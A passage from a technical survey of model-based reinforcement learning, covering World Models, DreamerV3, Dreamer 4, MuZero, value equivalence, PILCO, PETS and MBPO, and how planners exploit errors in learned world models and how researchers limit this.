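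Ha and Schmidhuber found that raising the temperature made exploits harder to find. This is probably because the controller makes a fireball vanish by steering the predictor's memory towards particular values. With more randomness in every predicted frame, the same movements have different results each time, so a trick that works in one game fails in the next. The search averages over 16 games, so it favours behaviour that works under many variations, such as stepping out of a fireball's path. The extra randomness also made the predicted game harder than the real one, because fireballs moved less predictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 survived 918 steps in the predicted game and 1,092 in the real one.

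At 1.30 the real score fell to 753. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that it fell because too much randomness makes the predicted game too difficult to learn from. When luck decides most games, improving the controller raises its average score only a little. The controller trained at 1.30 did, however, play more cautiously, and its results varied much less from game to game.

Choosing the temperature with the highest predicted score would have selected 0.10, which had the worst real score. Predicted scores fall as the temperature rises because each increase makes the predicted game harder, so predicted scores from different temperatures aren't comparable. Choosing the temperature with the smallest gap between predicted and real scores would also have failed, because the gap was 21 at 1.30 and 174 at 1.15, where the controller did much better. Finding the best temperature required comparing real scores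 from 500 games, even though the controller's weights were learned entirely from predicted experience.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a shorter version of the paper, presents the added randomness as a remedy for exploitation. The table supports this for one game, but its results appear to come from a single trained controller per temperature, so it doesn't show how much they would vary if training were repeated.

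### DreamerV3 and the first diamonds

Random play revealed enough of Take Cover because the player never leaves one room. It would reveal little of Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and craft tools in a new, randomly generated world each time. Diamonds lie deep underground, and researchers usually count eleven milestones on the way to getting one, from the first log to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

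For such games, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the agent plays with its current policy, retrains the model on the new recordings, and improves the policy inside the model. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), runs these steps at the same time as it plays. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

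Reinforcement learning on a model's rollouts, as in Doom and DreamerV3, is called *training in imagination*. DreamerV3 starts from a recorded state and runs the policy in the model for 15 steps. At each step, the model predicts the next state, its reward and whether the game continues. A value function then estimates the rewards beyond the last step, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to higher returns than the value function had estimated. During real play, the agent follows its policy without comparing plans.

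DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts cover less than a second of a 20-minute task that runs at 20 steps per second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a rollout that contains no reward has a return of about 96% of the value function's estimate for its last state. The model predicts the immediate consequences of actions, but the agent relies almost entirely on the value function to evaluate long-range consequences.

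Short rollouts from real states leave little time for errors to compound. Continued play in the real game should also expose exploits like the vanishing fireballs. If the policy learns a trick that works only in the model, the agent will try it in the real game, and the failure will enter the training data.

Predicted rewards can still mislead an agent early in training. Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialised reward predictor could predict large rewards and delay learning, so they set its final weights to zero at the start. They also mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into every predicted state distribution so that no prediction was ever completely certain. They did this to stabilise training, not to prevent the agent from exploiting the model.

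In Minecraft, the agent earned +1 the first time it obtained each of the twelve items and a small penalty for losing health. It learned from 100 million steps of its own play, or about 1,400 hours, without human recordings. It found at least one diamond in all ten training runs. Three model-free methods with the same number of steps found none, though some reached the iron pickaxe. The agent was still unreliable in individual games. Each run contained at least 2,700 games, and by the end of training the agent obtained a diamond in 0.4% of games.

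### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it play the game during training. Paid players had made the recordings, which include their mouse and keyboard actions, for an earlier OpenAI project. The researchers justify training only on recordings by pointing to robots, where letting a half-trained policy practise can be unsafe.

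Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the next frame from up to 9.6 seconds of earlier frames and actions. The agent then learns to imitate the players on 20 tasks, such as mining logs or crafting an iron pickaxe, and to predict the reward for completing a task. Finally, the world model stays fixed and generates rollouts from recorded situations, and the policy trains on them with reinforcement learning.

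Because no new play corrects the model's errors, the training procedure includes several protections against them. Half of the training mixture consists of recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks. The policy imitates these, but during this phase the model learns to predict future frames only from the other half, since a model trained on too many successes would predict success too often. The part of the network that predicts frames also has no access to the current task. Otherwise, it could learn that players who want an iron pickaxe tend to get one, whatever they do next. In the imagination phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitated behaviour, which is related to the pessimism that other offline methods use.

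A human player tested Dreamer 4's model on actions outside the recordings by attempting 16 tasks inside it, including building a wall and rowing a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would generate large structures that the player hadn't built. A policy trained in Oasis could therefore learn that placing a few blocks is enough to produce a large structure. Dreamer 4's model is also imperfect, since it retains only the last 9.6 seconds and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

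The model needed recorded actions for only a small part of its video. When Hafner and colleagues gave it actions for only 100 hours, it kept 85% of the improvement in one measure of image accuracy that it gained from the full set of actions. It could also apply what it had learned about actions in Minecraft's ordinary landscape to the Nether and the End, two areas it had seen only in video without actions. But a model that had never seen video of the Nether predicted scenes there poorly, so the video still had to cover the places a policy might visit.

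### What the offline diamonds are evidence for

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 test games (0.7%) in the real Minecraft. Before training in imagination, its policy had only imitated players and obtained none in 1,000 games. If the two policies were equally good, all seven successes would come from the same one about once in 64 times. The iron pickaxe results are firmer evidence that training in imagination helped. The success rate rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the average time in successful games fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. For easy items, the success rate stayed the same or fell slightly, as it did for cobblestone, from 97.2% to 95.9%.

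A policy can improve by training only on predicted experience and keep much of that improvement in the real game. But part of Dreamer 4's advantage over ordinary imitation came from starting with a trained world model. A policy that learned to imitate from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games, while one that started from the world model made one in 16.9%, before practising on any predicted rollouts.

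Dreamer 4's higher diamond rate doesn't make it a better player than DreamerV3, because the two faced different versions of the task.

| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | about 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Input | 64 × 64 image, inventory and health | 360 × 640 image only |
| Crafting | single abstract actions | mouse and keyboard in the game's menus |
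| Longest game | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

DreamerV3 also played with a modified rule for breaking blocks, so it didn't have to hold a key down for long. During its tests, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of tasks in an order set by people, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. Mining diamonds was also one of the 20 tasks marked in the recordings, so the agent did not have to discover the goal or the route to it.

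Hafner and colleagues report how often Dreamer 4 succeeded in the real game but not its predicted success rates. The Doom table shows how much higher a policy can score inside the model it was trained in than in the real game, but the size of that gap is unknown for Dreamer 4.

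## MuZero and models that predict only value

Dreamer's world model learns partly by reconstructing images, which contain many details that don't affect what the agent should do. A network of limited size that reproduces those details may have less capacity for the ones that matter. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom compressor reproduced bricks more reliably than monsters. An alternative is to train the model to predict only the quantities that a planner uses to score plans, such as rewards and values.

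### More accurate models that control worse

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model is trained to predict accurately but used to get a high return. They collected 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They measured each model's accuracy by its likelihood, the probability it assigned to the next states that actually occurred, and compared this with the return of a planner that used the model. Planners tended to get higher returns with models that had a higher likelihood on recordings of expert control, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole range of states.

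The team also searched for a model that had a low return despite a high likelihood, the measure of its accuracy. They took a cart-pole model with a return of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the return while keeping the likelihood high. The return fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that likelihood can miss a serious fault, but because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

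As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave transitions near an expert's path more weight in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a near-optimal path beforehand. *D-JEPA* (2026), a world model for manipulation tasks, concentrates part of its training near the point where the preferred action changes. Its developers had found that lower overall prediction error was not associated with better choices. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports the same for related models.

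### What MuZero predicts

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) went further and dropped the prediction of observations altogether. They introduced their agent, MuZero, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, and *Nature* published a version in 2020. MuZero builds on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by searching with the actual rules. MuZero doesn't have the rules, so it learns three functions:

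- The representation function turns past observations, such as the board or the screen, into a *hidden state*, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and a value.

To train MuZero, the program picks a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first position, and feeds the next five recorded actions into the dynamics function one at a time. After each action, it compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received, and the predicted value with the result of the game or, in Atari, with the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest. It also compares the predicted policy with how often MuZero's search had tried each action in that position. The program then adjusts all three functions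 together to reduce these errors.

This training never compares the hidden state with the real position. The hidden state can therefore omit anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and policies, and its numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Searching a tree of hidden states

Before each move, MuZero builds a tree that starts from the hidden state of the current position. It does this in many short passes called simulations. In each one, it moves down the tree by choosing, at every hidden state *z*, the action *a* with the highest

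Q(z, a) + c × P(a | z) × √(total visits to all actions at z) / (1 + N(z, a))

Q is the average return that earlier simulations predicted for the action, P is the probability that the learned policy gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. In searches of this size, *c* is about 1.25 (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). When the search reaches an untried action, it runs the dynamics function once and adds the new hidden state to the tree. Instead of simulating the rest of the game, it uses the value of that state to update the averages along the path.

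The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has rarely tried. After 100 visits, an untried action with probability 0.2 has a bonus of 2.5, while one with probability 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.01. In board games a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so the search will try the first action early and may never try the second. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks its move at random, with each action's probability proportional to its number of visits.

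MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. The best earlier agent, the model-free R2D2, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A version trained on 200 million frames per game instead of 20 billion reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with that much data.

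Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as the searches in training. In Atari, the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the learned policy did well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate, and that the policy had already learned most of what search could add.

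### Wrong about the world and right for the decision

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined when a model of this type is good enough. Their definition uses the *Bellman update*. Given a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to every state, the update is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

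T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The policy supplies the action *a*, and the model supplies the reward and the next state *s′*. Write T for the updates from one model and T̃ for those from another. The two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v(s) = T̃_π v(s) for every state s, every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose a courier can reach a town by motorway or by a back road. The motorway ends at the north gate or the south gate with equal probability, depending on traffic, and the back road always ends at the station. The customer lives midway between the gates, so arriving at either gate is worth 10, while the station is worth 7. The courier's model wrongly predicts that the motorway always ends at the north gate. Ignoring discounting and travel costs, the model's update for the motorway is 10, and the true update is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.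 The model gives the north gate twice its true probability, but the courier still correctly takes the motorway.

The next customer lives beside the north gate, so the south gate is now worth only 2.

| Customer's home | Motorway, real value | Motorway, predicted value | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the gates | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Beside the north gate | 6 | 10 | 7 |

The courier takes the motorway again, although the back road is now better, because the model is value equivalent only for the first customer. If the motorway can lead to just these three places, only the true probabilities give correct updates for both customers.

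Grimm and colleagues proved this in general. Adding policies or functions to the two sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and with enough of them only the true model remains. A model that has to serve every possible goal therefore can't leave anything out. With a full predictor, the courier could handle the second customer by changing only the values of the destinations, but with the value-equivalent model, the courier first has to learn that the motorway sometimes leads to the south gate.

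*VPFlow* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a value function that takes the goal as an input. It treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for that goal. This allows one model to serve many goals, but nothing in training makes the model keep details that matter only for goals it wasn't trained on.

Giving up this generality can let a small model support better decisions. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on data from random play in three small tasks, including cart-pole and moving between four rooms. Policies planned with value-equivalent models generally earned more reward than those planned with models trained for maximum likelihood, and the difference was largest for the models with the least capacity.

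### Plans that MuZero has not tried

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) introduced a version of value equivalence in which a model must give the correct long-run value for each policy in a set. Planning with such a model is guaranteed to be optimal only if the set includes every deterministic policy, as He and colleagues explain. MuZero, however, learns only from policies it has carried out.

Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurately MuZero's model predicts returns for policies other than those that produced its training data. They trained 30 agents on cart-pole, 30 on the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From states that the agents reached, they compared predicted returns with the returns in the real simulator. For the policy that had produced the data, predictions were almost exact over short horizons but got worse towards the 5 or 10 steps used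 in training. They then scored every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole and four in the other tasks. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models were also inaccurate for the policies that the same agents learned later. Searching more deeply won't help an agent find a better policy if its model doesn't predict that the policy is better.

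To isolate the model's effect on planning, the team replaced the value function in the search with random rollouts in the model. They also compared searches that used the learned policy's probabilities with searches that gave all actions equal probability. With equal probabilities, the search had some success in cart-pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned probabilities, it improved on the policy alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than a search with the true dynamics did, and it did not improve on the policy in Breakout.

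The learned policy helps because it favours actions that the agent often takes, where the model's errors are smaller. In cart-pole, the plans the guided search explored had smaller value errors than those from the unguided search. This works somewhat like pessimism, since the search mostly avoids plans that the model might overrate. But the policy's probabilities reflect how familiar an action is, not how uncertain the model is about it, so the search also misses unfamiliar plans that are better.

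The altered search lacked the value function that MuZero normally relies on. With its ordinary search, MuZero did substantially better than the learned policy alone throughout training. The tests also didn't include Go, where much longer searches continued to work well. Still, the tests suggest that MuZero's success depends on its policy and value function as much as on its model.

### When outcomes are random

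MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single next hidden state even if several outcomes are possible. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity assumptions, there is still a deterministic model that gives the correct expected value one step ahead. For the second customer, such a model could represent the motorway's outcome as a hidden state worth 6, although no real destination has that value.

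If the model instead draws its next state at random, MuZero's training method can favour a wrong model over the true one. The method draws one predicted outcome and penalises the squared difference between its value and the value of the real outcome. For the second customer, a model with the true probabilities predicts the wrong gate half the time, with a squared difference of 8² = 64, so its average penalty is 32. A model that wrongly predicts that the motorway leads to the station, worth 7, has an average penalty of (3² + 5²) / 2 = 17. Training therefore selects the station model, which makes the motorway look as good as the back road.

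Voelcker and colleagues call such a training objective *uncalibrated*. They correct it by sampling several predicted outcomes and subtracting an estimate of the variance of the outcomes' values from the penalty. In the example, this variance is 16 for the true model and zero for the station model, so the true model's penalty falls to 16, below the station model's.

The same method can also damage the value function, even if the model is perfect. When the model predicts the north gate and the courier arrives at the south gate, training pulls the north gate's value towards 2. Over many trips, the estimates for both gates drift towards 6, so the agent can no longer tell the gates apart by value. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately with temporal-difference learning.

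In experiments, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training on simulated humanoids but made less difference on simulated dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator itself is deterministic. This may be because randomness makes a model's errors harder to exploit, as it did in Doom.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, proved that a MuZero-style method can find a nearly optimal controller in a simpler class of problems, where the state changes linearly with normally distributed noise and the cost is quadratic. The method learns its model by predicting costs and needs only one sufficiently long recording. They also found a weakness in training on single steps. If the cost is the squared distance from a target, a point 3 m east of the target costs the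 same as a point 3 m north. The model could therefore use one orientation for the state it receives and another for the state it predicts. Each predicted cost would be correct, but feeding the predicted state back into the model would produce errors. Training on several steps in a row, as MuZero does, is one way to prevent this.

### Looking inside the hidden state

MuZero's rollouts contain no images, so their faults would be much harder to spot than those in a predicted Doom game, where a person can see that the monsters never fire. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations, and trained it together with MuZero on five games. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few predicted steps but were blurry by step 20. In the three Atari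 games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared sooner. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded image of the current screen.

Although the ball is missing from the decoded image, the agent still averaged 359 points per game, so its hidden state probably contained some information about the ball. The decoder could omit the ball with little penalty because it covers only a few pixels. A decoded image can therefore lack something that the agent uses.

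The decoder did not consistently help or hurt play. With it, the average score fell from 383 to 359 in Breakout and rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pac-Man. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had also found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate without qualitatively changing its behaviour. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies a different way to inspect an agent, by trying to recover its world model from its policy, its rewards and the values it gives to actions.

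Some later agents predict more than value because it helps them learn. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, also learns to match its predicted hidden state to the encoding of the real next observation, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Early in training, the value function is still poor and gives the model little guidance, whereas the next observation is informative from the start. Voelcker and colleagues needed an extra objective of this type to get beyond trivial performance on the humanoid tasks. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026), a paper on a robot controller, reports a related trade-off. The version that predicted only value was the fastest, at 0.11 seconds per prediction, but its value estimates were less accurate, which the paper attributes to leaving out predictions of the future state.

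## Simulated robots that learn their own physics

The state of a simulated robot is a short list of positions, joint angles and velocities, so a model can predict it directly, without images or MuZero's hidden states. Researchers use simulated robots to study how an agent can learn to move from little experience. Model-free methods often need millions or billions of steps (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, 2021), and a real robot would wear out before completing that many.

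### PILCO: predicting a range of states

Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) introduced an early method of this type in *PILCO*. Its model is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on similar recorded cases and reports more uncertainty when there are few of them. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to every step recorded so far.
2. Predict the range of states that the current policy would lead to over a whole trial.
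3. Adjust the policy to lower the expected cost, using exact derivatives of that cost.
4. Run the new policy on the real system and record what happens.

In the second step, PILCO feeds a bell curve of possible states into the model instead of a single state. Suppose the model's prediction of a pole's angle adds an error with a standard deviation of 1° at each step, and any deviation from upright grows by half per step as the pole tips. The standard deviation of the predicted angle is then √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.8° after two steps and 6.7° after five. A rollout that used only the most likely angle would show the pole upright throughout.

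PILCO's cost function is near 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. If the range of predicted states is wide, the expected cost can't be near 0 even when the most likely state is exactly on target, so the method favours policies with predictable results. Early in learning, when every policy is predicted to end far from the target, a wide range lowers the expected cost because it includes some chance of success, so the method tries uncertain policies.

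PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. Earlier methods that also started without expert knowledge needed at least ten times as much. But Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, and a single bell curve can't represent two separate outcomes. If a pole will fall either left or right, the curve that best summarises both outcomes is centred on upright, even though the pole will almost certainly not be upright.

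### PETS: several networks and sampled futures

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials Using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their method, PETS, trains an *ensemble* of five networks, each on a different random resample of the same recordings. Each network predicts the next state as a bell curve, whose width represents randomness in the world. Differences between the networks' predictions represent uncertainty due to limited data.

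To choose an action, PETS generates several hundred action sequences and predicts 20 futures for each. It predicts each future with one of the five networks, drawing the states at random from that network's curves, so the same sequence can end with the pole on the left in some futures and on the right in others. PETS scores each sequence by the average return of its 20 futures, generates new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this a few times. It then carries out the first action and replans. After each trial, it retrains the networks on all the data.

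On half-cheetah, the simulated runner, the model-free method Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) needed about 8 times as many steps as PETS to reach comparable performance. Proximal Policy Optimization, another model-free method, needed 125 times as many.

### What agreement between models can show

Suppose an ensemble of five networks predicts how far a walking robot will move in the next second. The training recordings contain many gentle pushes but no hard ones. They also contain leg swings at various speeds, but the foot cleared the floor in every swing.

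| Action | Five predictions, in metres | Average | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard push | −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.1 |
| Fast, low leg swing | 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.2 |

A planner with only the fifth network would pick the hard push, based on a prediction of 1.3 m. A planner that averages all five would pick the gentle push, which is the better choice. The disagreement among the networks also shows that they have too little data on hard pushes.

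The ensemble fails to detect the problem with the leg swing. All five networks have learned that faster swings carry the robot farther, but none was trained on an example of a foot catching the floor. Their predictions for the swing agree almost as closely as those for the gentle push, so the planner picks the swing and the robot trips. Resampling gives each network a slightly different selection of the recordings, but it can't add a case that none of the recordings contain.

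Networks of the same type also tend to extrapolate similarly. Five ReLU networks trained on the braking tests could all predict a braking distance of about 25 m at 100 km/h, half what the square law gives.

Shared errors also limit how much an ensemble reduces the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with ten equally good plans, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the average overestimate from 1.54 to 0.69. If each model's error for a plan instead combines a part common to all the models (standard deviation 0.8) and a part of its own (standard deviation 0.6), averaging five models lowers the overestimate only to 1.30, and averaging a thousand lowers it to 1.23.

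### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) addressed compounding error in *When to Trust Your Model*. Their method, MBPO, keeps an ensemble but uses it to train a policy rather than to compare plans at every step. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each state it reaches. MBPO then picks stored states at random, runs the current policy from each for a few steps in the model, and trains the policy on the predicted steps with SAC. These short runs are called *branched rollouts* because each branches off from a real trajectory.

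If a rollout has a 1% chance per step of reaching a state that could not occur in reality, only about one in 23,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps would stay realistic throughout, compared with 95% of five-step rollouts. Two hundred five-step rollouts contain as many predicted steps as one long rollout, and most of those steps are usable. However, the agent then depends on a value function to estimate rewards beyond the last step, as DreamerV3 later did.

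MBPO used rollouts of one to 25 steps, depending on the task and the stage of training. The paper's worst-case analysis favoured not using the model at all, but the paper justified short rollouts by measuring how well learned models predicted the results of new policies. On Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million.

Janner and colleagues also took a 450-step sequence of hops by a simulated one-legged robot and replayed it 1,000 times in the model. The predicted positions drifted until the hopping was hard to recognise, but the researchers found no sign that the policy was exploiting the model when they compared predicted and real returns.

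### The ball that went through the cup

Lutter and colleagues tested how much such design choices matter. They recorded 500 episodes from five stages of a model-free agent's training on each of five simulated tasks. The data ranged from random movement to near-optimal control and covered about one hour for cart-pole and five hours for a humanoid. They trained networks on these fixed recordings and used the networks in a planner. The planner compared 200 or 500 action sequences, looked 0.25 to 1.25 seconds ahead and replanned 50 or 100 times a second. They also ran the planner with the simulator itself as its model, which showed how much of any failure came from the learned physics.

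On four of the tasks, including cart-pole and a two-legged walker, planning with the learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the simulator. On the humanoid, every learned model failed. The planner found actions that the model predicted would let the body float in mid-air.

The team then subtracted the reward the planner obtained from the reward it had predicted. The planner rarely overestimated its reward when it used the simulator as its model, but it often did with learned models, and at nearly every step for the humanoid. On the other four tasks the most common difference was zero, so exploitation was frequent but less severe.

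One of those four was ball-in-cup, in which the agent swings a cup to catch a ball attached by a string. The planner sometimes tried to pull the ball into the cup through the bottom. When Lutter and colleagues gave the model fixed sequences of actions, it predicted that the ball would bounce off. Only the planner's search found movements for which the model failed to predict the collision, so a test on recorded actions would not have revealed the fault.

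These failures occurred when the planner averaged the rewards predicted by an ensemble of five networks. For networks that predict a single next state, using an ensemble doubled the reward on ball-in-cup and added up to 20% on the other solvable tasks, but going beyond five networks helped little. Lutter and colleagues still concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. They suggested including the planner in the model's training, so that the model becomes robust to the plans that the search finds.

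The state descriptions contained redundant numbers, such as the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, whose squares must add up to 1. A rollout might drift to a sine of 0.7 and a cosine of 0.8, whose squares add up to 1.13. No angle has that sine and cosine, so the training data contain no such state, and the model's next prediction is arbitrary. Planners often exploit these states. Adding noise to the inputs during training teaches a network to return to possible states. Networks that predict a bell curve could not solve ball-in-cup without this noise.

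The planner also needed a coarse time step of 1/20 to 1/25 of a second to earn a high reward on ball-in-cup, although the prediction error was about ten times as large as with a step of 1/50. This is another case of the objective mismatch described earlier. The model had to keep the simulated ball from passing through the cup, but it didn't need to predict exactly where the ball would bounce.

### Correcting a model by acting on it

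The planner in these experiments never learned from its failures, because the recordings were fixed. PILCO, PETS and MBPO instead retrain their models on what happens when the agent acts. In the walking example, the model predicts that the low leg swing will move the robot 0.7 m forward, but the robot tries it and trips. The recording of the fall enters the training data, and the retrained networks give lower predictions for similar swings. The planner then searches the corrected model, and if it finds another overrated action, the agent tries that one next.

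This loop collects data where the model's errors affect the agent's choices. In a comparison by Lutter and colleagues, a planner using a model trained only on random actions could swing the cart's pole up but couldn't balance it, because random actions had never held the pole near upright. An agent that kept learning would have reached those near-upright states on its first successful swing and could have recorded what happened there.

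The agent can correct its prediction only after the robot falls, since only the fall shows that the prediction was wrong. A simulated robot can be reset after a fall, but a real one may break. The loop also corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. If a long stride would move the robot 0.8 m but the networks all predict 0.3 m, the planner keeps choosing the gentle push. Without exploration, the agent never collects the data that would correct the error.

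A model corrected in this way also fits mainly the states its task leads to. Lutter and colleagues trained one model of the walker on recordings of standing and another on recordings of walking, then used each to plan running. Plans made with the standing model scored 395 out of 1,000 and those made with the walking model scored 504, compared with 590 for plans made with the simulator itself.

### Searching less thoroughly

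Another way to reduce exploitation is to limit the planner. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of the trade-off that Jiang and colleagues had found for planning horizons. If an agent picks the policy with the highest predicted return from a restricted set, then

loss ≤ (best possible return − best return in the set) + 2 × (largest prediction error in the set)

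Prediction error here means the gap between a policy's predicted and real returns. Adding policies to the set can only lower the first term, because a new policy may be better, and can only raise the second, because the model's prediction for a new policy may be far off.

Arumugam and colleagues restricted the set in two new ways. In the first, the agent plans as if a fraction ε of its actions will be random. With four possible actions and ε = 0.1, the intended action happens 92.5% of the time, so a plan that needs ten exact actions in a row works only 46% of the time. The planner therefore prefers plans that still work after small deviations. It also rejects good plans that need precision, so ε should not be too high. On random problems like those Jiang and colleagues used, intermediate values of ε worked best, and the best value fell as the agent got more data. Arumugam and colleagues suggest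 that planning for random actions may help partly by shortening the effective horizon, since random actions make distant rewards harder to predict.

The second restriction limits the size of the policy. The team trained a model of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, on 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained policy networks inside it, each with one hidden layer of between 1 and 2,000 units. Performance in the model kept improving with policy size, but performance in the actual task declined beyond about 250 units, on average over 40 runs. As with the temperature in Doom, finding the right size required tests in the actual task.

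*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) uses a much smaller search than PETS. A learned policy proposes five action sequences, and the model predicts each one three steps ahead. The planner adjusts each sequence once in the direction that most increases its score, then carries out the first action of the best one. The score includes predicted rewards, a value for the last state and a small penalty where several value functions disagree. Each decision takes 15 model evaluations, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner in TD-MPC2, an earlier method.

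The light search worked well when the policy was already good. On 24 simulated tasks, it raised the average score by 20.5% over BMPC, a method that trains its policy to imitate a sampling planner. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it averaged 433 on eight of the tasks, compared with 367 for the policy alone and 657 for TD-MPC2's own planner. A search that stays close to the policy's proposals probably has fewer model errors to exploit, but with the weaker policy it also missed much better plans.

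Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation by comparing predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. They called the gaps "quite small" over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the prediction horizon was short enough and that replanning at every step compensated for errors.

The check covered one task and used a version of the method built on the first Dreamer, without the penalty for disagreement. That version earned an average return of 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the accurate predictions were for a policy that performed poorly. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other tasks may be less accurate. They also think errors in the model may explain why longer horizons and more adjustments per decision lowered performance on some tasks.

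### Asking which prediction looks real

Some of these errors are easy for a person to spot. Anyone who watched the predicted ball pass through the cup would know the model was wrong, even if the agent never tried the plan. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using such judgements to repair a model. A person sees two predicted futures and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which future is better for the task might pick one where the agent reaches its goal by walking through a wall.

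Training then treats the model's own probabilities as a prediction of the person's choice. If ℓ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of a future, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a wall. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through and 0.2 to staying put. For a single step, the formula reduces to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), so the model predicts a 25% chance that the person will pick staying put. When the person picks it, training raises the probability of staying put relative to that of passing through.

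RENEW trains an ensemble of three networks and asks more often about states where they disagree, because most questions would otherwise be wasted on steps that the model already predicts well. After each round of answers, RENEW retrains the networks and measures their disagreement again.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on mazes, using networks that had each learned from 500 recorded steps. The table shows the percentage of steps the models predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 answers.

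| Maze size | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

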